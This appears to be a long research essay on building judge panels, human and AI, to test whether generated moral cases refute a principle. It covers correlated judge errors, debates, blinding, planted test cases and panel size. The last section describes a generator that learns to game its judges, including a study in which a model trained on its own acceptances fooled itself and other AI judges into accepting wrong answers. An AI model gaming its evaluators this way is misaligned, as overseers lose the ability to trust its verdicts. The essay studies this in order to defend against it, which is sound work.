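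Organisers who do want judges to vote again after hearing the arguments can test, without an answer key, whether the advocates' skill decided the vote. Carro and colleagues had each model argue both sides of every question in their simultaneous debates, and OpenAI's o3 still won more than 70% by their measure, so skill mattered as well as the side. A panel could have two advocates debate Push before one group of judges, then swap sides and debate it before another. If both groups agree with whichever side the stronger advocate took, the votes reflect the advocates' skill, and the organisers should use the votes they collected before the debate.

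## Does a larger or more diverse panel correct its members' errors?

A larger panel corrects its members' random mistakes because they cancel out. But a manipulative case pushes many judges the same way, so a larger panel reaches the wrong verdict more reliably. Adding more varied judges helps only if they don't fall for the same cases as everyone else.

### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, gave the classic argument for large panels in 1785. His jury theorem concerns a question with one right and one wrong answer. If every judge is more likely than not to be right, and the judges make their mistakes independently, then a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows, approaching 100% accuracy.

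If nine judges are each right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 73% of the time. That is the sum of the probabilities that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine judges are right, which are about 25%, 25%, 16%, 6% and 1%.

The theorem also works in reverse. If a manipulative case lowers each judge's chance of being right to 40%, the majority is right only about 27% of the time, and adding judges makes things worse:

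| Judges | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 9 | 73% | 27% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Averaging ratings doesn't avoid the problem, because adding members reduces chance error but doesn't correct a misjudgment that most people share. In the earlier comparison of wordings, the manipulative case had a true average of 5.2 under the generator's favourite wording, just above the cutoff of 5. A panel of 20 would accept it 70% of the time, and a panel of 200 would accept it 95% of the time, because the larger panel measures the inflated average more precisely. The larger panel would also accept the sound case, which had a true average of 5.3, 99% of the time instead of 79%.

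### When judges make the same mistakes

Condorcet's assumption that judges err independently rarely holds. Researchers usually measure the dependence with the correlation r between two judges' errors, which is 0 if one judge's mistakes don't help predict the other's and 1 if both always err on the same cases.

If a single judge's error has variance v, the average error of n judges has variance v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent judges, it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

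m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine judges with r = 0.3 are equivalent to 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent judges. Adding more soon helps very little, because m, the equivalent number of independent judges, can never exceed 1/r. A hundred judges with r = 0.3 are equivalent to only 3.3 independent ones, while nine judges with r = 0.1 are equivalent to 5. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, caution that such a number measures how much independent information a panel provides and doesn't predict how often its majority will be right.

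Manipulative cases create this correlation even if the judges never speak to each other. Suppose a third of cases are manipulative, and each judge is right 80% of the time on ordinary cases and 20% of the time on manipulative ones. Each judge is then right 60% of the time overall, as before, but r is now 0.33 (the variance in accuracy between cases, 0.08, divided by 0.6 × 0.4). A majority of nine is right on 98% of the ordinary cases and 2% of the manipulative ones, or 66% overall instead of 73%. Adding more judges can't raise the panel's overall accuracy above 67%.

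A little evidence suggests that details of a moral case push people in the same direction. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a survey in which 20 people judged several versions of ambiguous dilemmas. Changes to the relationships involved, the emotional tone and the consequences each made people more willing, on average, to break a rule. Some of those changes, especially to the consequences, may have been good reasons to break it, so the shifts weren't necessarily errors, but if they were, a panel of 2,000 people would have made them too.

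### What voting added to a debate

The best recent test with human judges is the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, which had 507 participants. It covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or haven't built reliable supersonic aircraft. They then chose between two specific claims, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research and lost interest. Most participants then read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again.

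| Who decided | Right before the debate | Right after the debate | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single judges (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Majority of three (72 groups) | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Three votes weighted by confidence (72 groups) | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Individuals who then talked to other people (127 people) | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Individuals who then talked to two AI models (105 people) | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

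Only the improvements in the first three rows were statistically significant. A separate group of 89 people read a debate on one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. They were right 58.4% of the time, which was not reliably better than guessing.

For single judges, 57.6% accuracy isn't reliably better than guessing either, but the debate must have done more than confuse people. Those who started with the correct general belief went from 62% right to 70%, whereas random guessing would have lowered their accuracy to about 50%. Those who started with the false belief went from 20% to 44%.

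The groups behind the voting results never voted together. The researchers assembled them afterwards from people who had read the same debate and answered alone, so the votes were independent of any discussion. Most of the 20-point rise came from the debate. In the three conditions that supplied the voters, individuals were right about 48% of the time before the debate and 59% after it. The majority vote was therefore less accurate than a typical individual before the debate (43%) and more accurate after it (62.5%), as Condorcet's theorem predicts when individual accuracy crosses 50%. Voting itself probably added about four points, but this is a rough estimate because the groups included only 216 of the 324 people in those conditions.

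Weighting votes by confidence was the most accurate method in the experiment, but it was right for only two more of the 72 groups than a simple majority vote. Confidence was somewhat informative, since judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges in that analysis. But on a moral panel, confidence may measure how strongly someone holds a principle, or how vivid the case was. A generator could then gain influence by making the judges it fools feel certain.

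The groups' composition mattered more than the voting rule. After the debate, the majority was right 83% of the time when most members held the true general belief, but only 42% of the time when most held the false one. Two members who think nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft will tend to make the same mistake about American policy on such aircraft, and the third member can't outvote them.

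### Voting or talking it over

Discussion might correct wrong answers that a vote would only count. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, groups of people chatted online for three to ten minutes after the debate, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Of 127 people, six corrected a wrong answer during the discussion and seven abandoned a right one. Average confidence rose from 66 to 71 on a 100-point scale, so the discussion made people more confident but not more accurate. Talking to two AI models, each defending one of the claims, had much the same result.

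The experiment's most worrying result about minorities concerns only AI judges. The researchers told AI models to hold either the true or the false general belief and put them in panels where one side had a majority of one. In some panels, every judge was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4. Other panels mixed five models and gave each judge a different demographic profile. The table shows how often judges in the minority changed their answer during discussion:

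| Panel of AI judges | Correct minority gave way | Mistaken minority gave way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| 7 copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied judges from 58% to 64%, but lowered the accuracy of panels of seven copies of one model from 51% to 48%. Accuracy fell more, from 49% to 44%, when three copies were required to agree. In uniform panels, correct minorities gave in to the majority more often than mistaken ones did. In varied panels, mistaken minorities gave in more often, though this reversal was statistically significant only for panels of seven. The judges in varied panels differed in both model and profile, so the results can't separate the effects of the two.

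The human judges showed nothing comparable, and the AI judges were partly playing a role, so an organiser shouldn't cite this result as evidence that diverse groups of people protect a correct minority.

Discussion can help when people know different things. *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which 135 three-person groups chose among four job candidates. In most groups, each member had only part of the information, and the best candidate stood out only if they pooled it. When all three members initially favoured the same wrong candidate, 7% of groups chose correctly. When members disagreed but all favoured wrong candidates, 26% did. When they disagreed and one favoured the best candidate, 62% did. Groups that began with disagreement talked for longer and mentioned more of the facts.

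Judges on a moral panel have less information to pool, because each of them reads the whole of Push. Discussion could still show them that somebody missed a sentence or overlooked a consideration. But when Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave every member all of the information, members had no missing facts to learn from each other, and all 19 groups chose correctly. That task also had a best candidate, whereas a judge who changes their mind about Push may only have joined the majority.

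### What mixed juries do differently

Research on mock juries comes closer to moral judgment, because jurors decide on guilt and punishment. *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (Sommers, 2006) compared all-White juries of six with juries of four White and two Black members. Each jury discussed the trial of a Black defendant. The mixed juries exchanged a wider range of information. The Black jurors' contributions only partly explain this, because White jurors also cited more facts from the case, and made fewer errors, when they sat on a mixed jury.

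White jurors on mixed juries were more lenient even before the discussion began. Knowing who else was on the jury may have made them think harder or worry about seeming prejudiced. Either way, a diverse panel whose judges never meet probably wouldn't get this benefit.

Better discussion didn't obviously change the outcome. The Brown Daily Herald's *Diversity leads to more thorough group decision-making, study finds* (2006) reports that the 14 all-White and 15 mixed juries reached similar decisions. With so few juries, though, the study could have missed even a fairly large difference.

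The Journal of Politics blog's *Is diversifying groups enough for minority views to shape decisions?* describes a much larger experiment, in which several thousand Americans were randomly assigned to juries of six and decided how harshly to punish companies whose conduct had led to an injury. People of colour favoured harsher punishment on average. After the first round of discussion, jurors of every background privately preferred harsher punishment if their jury had more people of colour. But juries with more people of colour did not reach harsher unanimous verdicts.

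Being outnumbered only partly explains why jurors of colour had trouble moving the verdict. Any juror whose view was far from the rest of the group's had this trouble, but the disadvantage was about 50% larger for jurors of colour than for White jurors with equally unusual views. A private vote would at least have counted each juror's opinion once, which is a good reason for a panel to collect private votes and never require agreement. If organisers also want a discussion, they can hold it after the first vote, take a second private vote, and report both results.

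### Recruiting AI judges

AI judges are cheap to add, but they often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another. On the main set of questions, the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. On a second set, the majority was right 77.7% of the time, compared with 84.2% for the best model.

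In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had AI judges mark essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. No jury of these judges was clearly more accurate than its best member, because the judges tended to err on the same items.

Using more capable models doesn't stop panel members from sharing errors. Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92% of the time when choosing the better of two responses, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The three models were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from different companies.

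None of these tasks involved moral judgement. Moral cases have no answer key that organisers could use to identify the best single judge, so a panel of models may still be safer than one model.

Human judges may be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the sentence questions were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. However, Kohli treated the majority answer of 100 people as correct, so the study could not detect mistakes that most of them shared, which are the mistakes a manipulative case exploits.

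### Which differences between judges help?

Suppose five of nine judges come from one group and four from another, and their errors correlate at 0.3 within each group but only 0.05 between the groups. The average correlation is then about 0.16, and the nine judges are equivalent to 3.9 independent ones, compared with 2.6 if all nine came from one group. If the correlation between the groups is also 0.3, mixing them has no benefit.

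Judges with different opinions don't necessarily make independent errors. Suppose half of a panel rates a plain description of Push at 3.5 because they mostly count lives, while the other half rates it at 6.3. If a gory description adds half a point to everyone's rating, the average rises from 4.9 to 5.4, the same increase as on a panel of like-minded people. If the gore affects only one half, the average rises only to 5.15, but that still crosses the cutoff of 5.

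There is some evidence on each of the obvious ways to vary a panel, though none of it measures how strongly judges' errors on moral cases are correlated:

- **Training.** Philosophers and other graduates showed order effects of about the same size and in the same direction, so mixing them wouldn't cancel those effects. Ethicists may be harder to sway by mentioning only the deaths or only the rescue, but that result was uncertain.
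- **Culture.** People in the 12-country study described earlier moved towards AI moral advice, so an international panel isn't automatically immune to it. Different cultures may still respond differently to a particular wording or detail.
- **Moral outlook.** The corporate punishment experiment shows that groups can differ in what they think a wrongdoer deserves. It doesn't show that they fall for different tricks. Recruiting both supporters and opponents of the numbers principle should help against one specific error, bending a verdict to protect a principle, because the two sides would bend it in opposite directions.
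- **Model family.** Using models from different companies barely helped in the tests above. Hossain and colleagues got further by mixing strong and weak models, since adding five weaker models to six strong ones raised their worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. But on the main set of questions, the mixed panel's majority was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models from different companies (91.5% against 93.3%).

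Mixing people with AI models may be more promising. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) compares the considerations that people and models raised about the same dilemmas. For every model tested, among the points that only one side raised, the human points were more often about consequences, harm and benefit, and the AI points were more often about practical wisdom or framing. People and models may therefore overlook different things, although the researchers deliberately chose dilemmas where people had raised many points that the models missed. Panelists who raise different considerations may also still make the same errors in the final verdict.

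Organisers can test a proposed mix of judges without knowing the right verdict on any case. They could show each group a plain and a slanted description of the same facts. If the slanted wordings that sway one group don't sway another, combining the groups will dilute the effect. If both groups shift together on nearly every case, combining them will do little to reduce it.

### When disagreement isn't a mistake

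The jury theorem assumes that one answer is right and that judges who give the other have made an error. On a moral question, the minority may instead have different values. Kohli acknowledges that even with questions about sentences, the majority answer to a contested question may be popular without being correct.

An average hides this kind of split. Push gets an average of 5 if every judge rates it 5, but also if two thirds rate it 7 and the rest rate it 1. The judges who rate it 1 think that pushing the hiker is extremely good, and the organisers shouldn't average away their disagreement as if it were measurement error.

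Organisers can check for signs that a disagreement is about values. If it is, the judges should understand the facts in the same way, and each should give the same verdict when the case is repeated or reworded. Each judge's verdicts should also be consistent across cases, so someone who approves of Push because it saves more lives should approve of Drop for the same reason. A judge who reverses after a change of wording is more likely to be confused or manipulated. A single reversal is weak evidence, though, given how many verdicts changed unprompted in the retest study described earlier.

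A majority and a minority can both be stable and coherent, and either can still be wrong. The panel's vote can't show which one is, and recruiting more judges would only measure the split more precisely. The organisers can then report that anyone who thinks pushing the hiker is wrong has to give up the numbers principle, while anyone who thinks it permissible doesn't. This conditional result doesn't refute the principle for everyone, but it shows people what their own verdict commits them to.

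When the public is divided, a panel's single verdict depends on whom the organisers recruit. Suppose two thirds of the public would rate Push 7 and one third would rate it 1. A representative panel averages 5 and accepts the refutation, while a panel with equal numbers from each side averages 4 and rejects it. Neither panel has made a mistake about the case. Before the generator submits anything, organisers should therefore decide whom the panel is meant to represent. They should also publish each side's votes along with the total.

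## How would the defences work together on one case?

Once organisers have decided whom a panel should represent, they have to fit the five defences into one procedure, and some of the defences conflict. A defender has to name the principle that blinding hides. Judges who read one case in two wordings can easily guess what the organisers are testing. The experts who are best at finding faults in a case are also the most likely to recognise it. Most of these conflicts are about timing, so organisers can ease them by controlling what each person learns and when.

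No published experiment appears to test all five defences together on moral cases. The closest is probably the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues, who collected people's answers in stages. But they used factual claims, and they didn't test different wordings or hide what the debate was about.

Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) used similar stages in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*. They asked 25 people, mostly psychologists, to predict whether 25 published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Participants wrote down private estimates with reasons, saw their group's anonymous estimates, discussed them, and made new private estimates. The average estimate was on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 findings. After discussion, 254 individual estimates improved, 121 got worse and 250 stayed the same. Discussion had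 a better result here than in Carro and colleagues' study, perhaps because these participants had relevant training and noticed different things in the papers.

Neither study shows how such stages would affect moral verdicts, so the example below is only an illustration. All its ratings are invented.

### Preparing the case

Suppose one of the generator's 1,000 cases against the numbers principle is called Diver. Water is pouring through a pipe into a pump room where five workers are trapped. A diver is there to repair the pipe. You can start a pump that will drag him into the opening, where his body will block the flow. He will die, the five will live, and nothing else can save them. In the generator's own text, you "stuff a terrified man into a pipe like a cork".

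An auditor first reduces this text to a list of facts. Two writers, who know neither the principle nor the verdict the generator wants, each turn the list into a plain description:

- Death first: "You can kill the diver by starting the pump, which will drag him into the pipe. His body will block it, and the five workers will live."
- Rescue first: "You can save the five workers by starting the pump, which will drag the diver into the pipe. His body will block it, and he will die."

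The writers work from the list because the generator's text could influence them too. *Biased and Biasing* compares a series of checks to slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, but an error gets through only where the holes line up. They tend to line up when every checker sees the same biasing information.

Readers who won't be judging the case then answer factual questions about each version, including what stops the water. Suppose an early draft said, "You can save the five workers by starting the pump, but it will drag a diver into the pipe." Some readers would think the pump stops the water and the diver's death is a side effect, which makes the case more like Switch than Push. AI writers have made this mistake before. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 couldn't reliably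 keep the two structures apart when it wrote both at once, so the researchers had it write them separately. Current models are surely better at this, but checking takes only a few minutes.

Researchers who generate dilemmas in bulk usually check less than this:

- Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, generated 4,532 short moral cases and rejected 318 of them with software that scores moral vocabulary. When they later had a model add irrelevant details to the cases, two experts checked the additions and stopped after 30 cases because they agreed almost completely.
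- For *D2VBench* (2026), two people reviewed every dilemma, and experts on values settled their disagreements.
- For *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), two people checked a random 100 of 690 generated requests for moral advice.

These checks catch badly written or unrealistic cases. They weren't designed to detect when an irrelevant feature of a case produces the verdict, so a panel can't rely on them alone.

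The defender isn't a judge, so it can see the principle and the case from the start. It prepares its objection before the judges begin, and organisers keep it sealed until the judges have submitted their blind verdicts. For Diver, the defender argues that people are reacting to the man's role, which it considers irrelevant. He came to repair the pipe, so using him to plug it looks like treachery. The defender submits a version in which he is exploring the reservoir with permission. A second auditor confirms that nothing else has changed, and a separate group of judges gives this version an average of 5.2.

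### From the blind verdict to the final vote

The organisers recruit 126 judges from the general public and warn them that some descriptions may be slanted. They randomly assign 63 judges to each wording. All 126 read Diver first, then three cases aimed at other principles. Other groups start with those other cases to counterbalance the order, but only the first verdict in each session counts towards a case's result.

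The judges rate starting the pump on a scale from 1 (clearly permissible) to 7 (clearly impermissible), because the numbers principle is about what is permissible. The cutoff is still 5. The judges also state their confidence, and the software then locks their answers.

| | Judges who started with death first | Judges who started with rescue first |
|---|---|---|
| Blind verdict | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| Verdict on the other wording | 5.5 | 5.3 |
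| Final vote | 5.3 | 5.1 |

Some evidence from AI judges supports locking in an answer early. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, had a model judge solutions to school arithmetic problems. The model still accepted 72% of wrong solutions when told to recompute the answer and compare, but only 1% when it had to commit to its own answer first. The benefit for a moral panel is narrower, because committing early protects judges only from what they learn later, such as the principle or the defender's argument.

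Judges see the other wording only after the three unrelated cases. By then it can't affect the blind verdict, even if it reveals what the organisers are testing. In the table, the second reading moved the averages by only 0.1. That isn't very reassuring, since judges may have repeated their earlier answers to look consistent, but a large change would have been a clear warning.

The organisers then ask the judges what they think Diver was testing and whether they have seen a case like it before. Asking earlier would have started them guessing. Wintle and colleagues had a similar problem, because some participants might already know whether a finding had held up. They left out ten findings that had been in the news, and asked anyone confident of knowing an outcome to stay out of that discussion. That wouldn't be enough for ethicists, who will see at once that Diver is a disguised version of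 Push, so here the ethicists audit cases and don't vote. A few of the other judges may also know the trolley problem, so the organisers should publish the result with and without them.

Next, the judges learn the principle. They can't forget it, so they can't give a blind verdict on any other case that attacks it. Organisers should therefore collect all of a judge's blind verdicts before revealing anything, or recruit new judges for the next case.

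AI judges have an advantage here, because organisers can use a fresh copy for every case. They need to do this because a long session can change a model's views. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* reports that GPT-5 changed 55% of its stated positions on moral and safety questions after ten rounds of debate. Organisers should also avoid using a model to judge text it wrote. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* did not use the model that had rewritten its dilemmas to judge them, in case that model favoured its own writing.

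The judges then read one statement of up to 150 words from the defender and one from the case's advocate, who argues that Diver refutes the principle. Half of the judges read the defender's statement first. The defender makes its point about treachery, and the advocate answers that the version without the treachery still averaged 5.2. All the judges then vote again in private.

### Three possible results

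The organisers wrote down their rules before the generator submitted anything:

- **Refuted:** the blind average reaches 5 under both wordings, no checkable objection succeeds, and the final vote stays at 5 or above in both groups.
- **Not refuted:** the blind average is below 5 under both wordings, or the principle turns out not to permit the act in the first place.
- **Unresolved:** anything else, for example when the two wordings fall on different sides of the cutoff.

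Under these rules, Diver refutes the numbers principle. If the version without treachery had averaged 4.6, the result would have been unresolved, because that kind of objection only suspends the verdict.

The case would also have been unresolved if the final vote had fallen below 5. The organisers could then have repeated the exchange with new judges and the advocates' sides swapped, but only if the case mattered enough to justify repeating it.

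### What does a second wording buy?

Doctors face a similar trade-off when they require two positive tests before making a diagnosis. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) call this the AND rule in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*. It usually makes a positive result more trustworthy, but it misses more people who are ill. How well it performs depends on whether the two tests give wrong results for the same patients.

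If each wording wins acceptance for an unsound case with probability p, and the two acceptances have correlation r, the chance that an unsound case passes both is:

p² + r × p(1 − p)

The last part is the covariance, which also appears in the formula for two tests in *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of infected sheep.

The illustrative panel accepted 5% of its 990 unsound cases and 90% of its 10 sound ones. Suppose it now has to accept a case under both wordings, and that these rates apply to each:

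| Relation between the two results | Unsound cases accepted | Sound cases accepted | Share of refutations that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.5 | 8.1 | 77% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 26 | 8.55 | 25% |
| Always the same | 50 | 9 | 15% |

A correlation of 0.5 has the same effect as if half of the 50 false refutations had a flaw that survives any rewording, while the other half faced a fresh 5% chance of passing. All 25 in the first group would pass, along with about one from the second. A case that won only because of the phrase "like a cork" belongs in the second group. If Diver had won only because of the man's role, it would belong in the first, because both descriptions say that he came to repair the pipe. The defender helps with the first group because it can challenge a fact that every wording shares.

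The table uses the same correlation for sound and unsound cases, but the two could differ. If sound cases failed independently while unsound ones had a correlation of 0.5, the panel would keep 8.1 sound cases and 26 unsound ones, so about 24% of its refutations would be real.

It's hard to say which row is realistic. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* suggests that symptoms such as fever and loss of taste may be roughly independent because they reflect different aspects of a disease. Two descriptions of the same facts differ less than those symptoms do.

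The available measurements cover a different situation, in which several AI judges read the same text. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the errors of juries of copies of one model had correlations of 0.66 to 0.97 on one set of questions. Zhou found correlations of only 0.29 to 0.38 between judges from three model families when they assessed wrong answers. Organisers would have to measure the correlation themselves for human judges and two wordings of a moral case.

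The strict rule rejects fewer sound cases here than in the earlier comparison of wordings, because the panel is larger. A sound case with a true average of 5.3 passed each wording 79% of the time with 20 judges per wording, and passes 92% with 63.

If errors are independent, about 96 of the 1,000 cases are unresolved because they pass one wording and fail the other, and only about 2 of those 96 are sound. Organisers should probably leave most of the 96 unresolved.

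### How many judges does it take?

The 63 judges per wording come from a standard formula. A test at the 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d between two groups if each group has about 15.7/d² people. The average published framing effect is d = 0.5, which requires 63 people per group. The estimate corrected for publication bias is d = 0.22, which requires about 324.

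If the smaller estimate of 0.22 is right, 63 judges per wording are too few, because a comparison with that many would detect the effect less than a quarter of the time. In Diver, the two blind averages differed by 0.4 points, which is about the size of that smaller effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 1.0, so the wording may have had no influence or quite a lot.

Testing all 1,000 cases under both wordings with 63 judges each would take 126,000 first verdicts. If organisers tried the second wording only on cases that passed the first, they would need about 67,000 first verdicts and accept the same cases. But they would not know which of the failed cases would have been unresolved under both wordings.

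Using 324 judges per wording for every case would take 648,000 verdicts, which is hard to justify. An effect of 0.22 matters mainly for cases close to the cutoff, so organisers could plan in advance to recruit more judges for those. The Diver case would qualify, since one of its blind averages was 5.2, and would need another 522 judges.

### Planting cases with known faults

All these calculations depend on the 5% and 90% acceptance rates, which organisers can't observe on real submissions because nobody knows which cases are sound. They can estimate both rates by mixing in cases they already know to be sound or unsound.

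An easy way to make an unsound case is to break the link between the case and the principle. A planted version of Diver could mention, near the end, a valve that would stop the water without hurting anybody. The numbers principle would then not permit killing the diver, so condemning the killing wouldn't refute the principle. But this tests only whether someone reads carefully. To test resistance to slant, organisers can take a case that reliably averages 4 in plain language and have a skilled writer reword it to score as high as possible without changing the facts.

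Planted sound cases should attack principles that hardly anyone would defend, such as Cephalus' rule that you must always return what you owe. Judges might recognise Socrates' counterexample, in which a friend who has gone mad asks for his weapons back, so the planted case could instead describe a drunk friend who wants his car keys back.

A small number of planted cases isn't enough to estimate a panel's error rate precisely. If a panel accepts 5 of 100 unsound cases, its true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, or 20 to 109 false refutations among the real submissions. The same 100 cases would also give a rough idea of the correlation. If five pass each wording, the organisers should expect none, two or three, or all five to pass both, depending on which row of the table is right.

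Organisers may also want to score individual judges. Wintle and colleagues mention a method that gives experts more weight if they do well on "seed" questions with known answers. They warn that accuracy scores are unstable with fewer than 20 questions per person, so scoring would take up a lot of each judge's time.

Planted cases can also show that a check can reject a case at all. Kilov and colleagues had a similar worry when all eight of the main models they tested passed, so they ran a much smaller model that they expected to do badly, and it scored clearly lower. If a panel rejects none of its planted unsound cases, its approval of Diver means very little.

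The main limitation is that organisers can only plant faults they have thought of. Planted sound cases will also tend to be obvious, so the panel will probably accept them more often than subtle sound cases.

### Generators that learn the protocol

One objection is that a generator will adapt to any fixed procedure. If it learns which cases pass under two wordings, it will stop relying on phrases such as "like a cork" and slant the facts instead. The results under the two wordings then become more strongly correlated, and the number of false refutations rises from 2.5 towards 50, even if every judge is as careful as before. If the generator also gets better at fooling judges under a single wording, the number will rise above 50.

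Zhou shows how badly this can go when the judges are AI models. A small model wrote answers to arithmetic problems, judged them itself, and was trained to produce more of what it had accepted. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that was correct stayed at about 20%. Other companies' models also accepted more of the wrong answers, although the small model hadn't been trained to fool them. When an answer passed only if three models from different families all accepted it, 55% of the wrong answers passed, up from 44% before the training. Training the small model against all three judges at once didn't solve the problem.

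Those models were small, and the researcher had prevented them from reasoning at length. The gap was much smaller when they could reason. Human judges may also be harder to fool systematically. But any generator rewarded for acceptance is under the same pressure, and a judge of arithmetic can at least work out the right answer independently.

The best response is probably to give the generator less to learn from. Organisers could report results only at the end of a round and never say which stage a case failed at. They should keep the planted cases secret and never use them as feedback. Zhou's correct answers could reveal the problem only because neither the judge nor the training process had access to them.

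Organisers could also change the protocol between rounds, but that makes rounds harder to compare. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* found that two structured ways of asking AI models for a verdict produced the same answer only 68% of the time. With a third, free-form way added, all three agreed only 36% of the time. It would be safer to keep the question, scale and cutoff the same and change the things a generator could exploit, such as who rewrites the cases and how.

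Keeping the procedure secret also has a drawback, because outsiders can't check it. Organisers could deposit the full protocol with a third party before each round and publish it afterwards, along with the planted cases. They would then need new planted cases for the next round. The faults that auditors and defenders have just found are a good source for these, because they show what the generator has learned to do.
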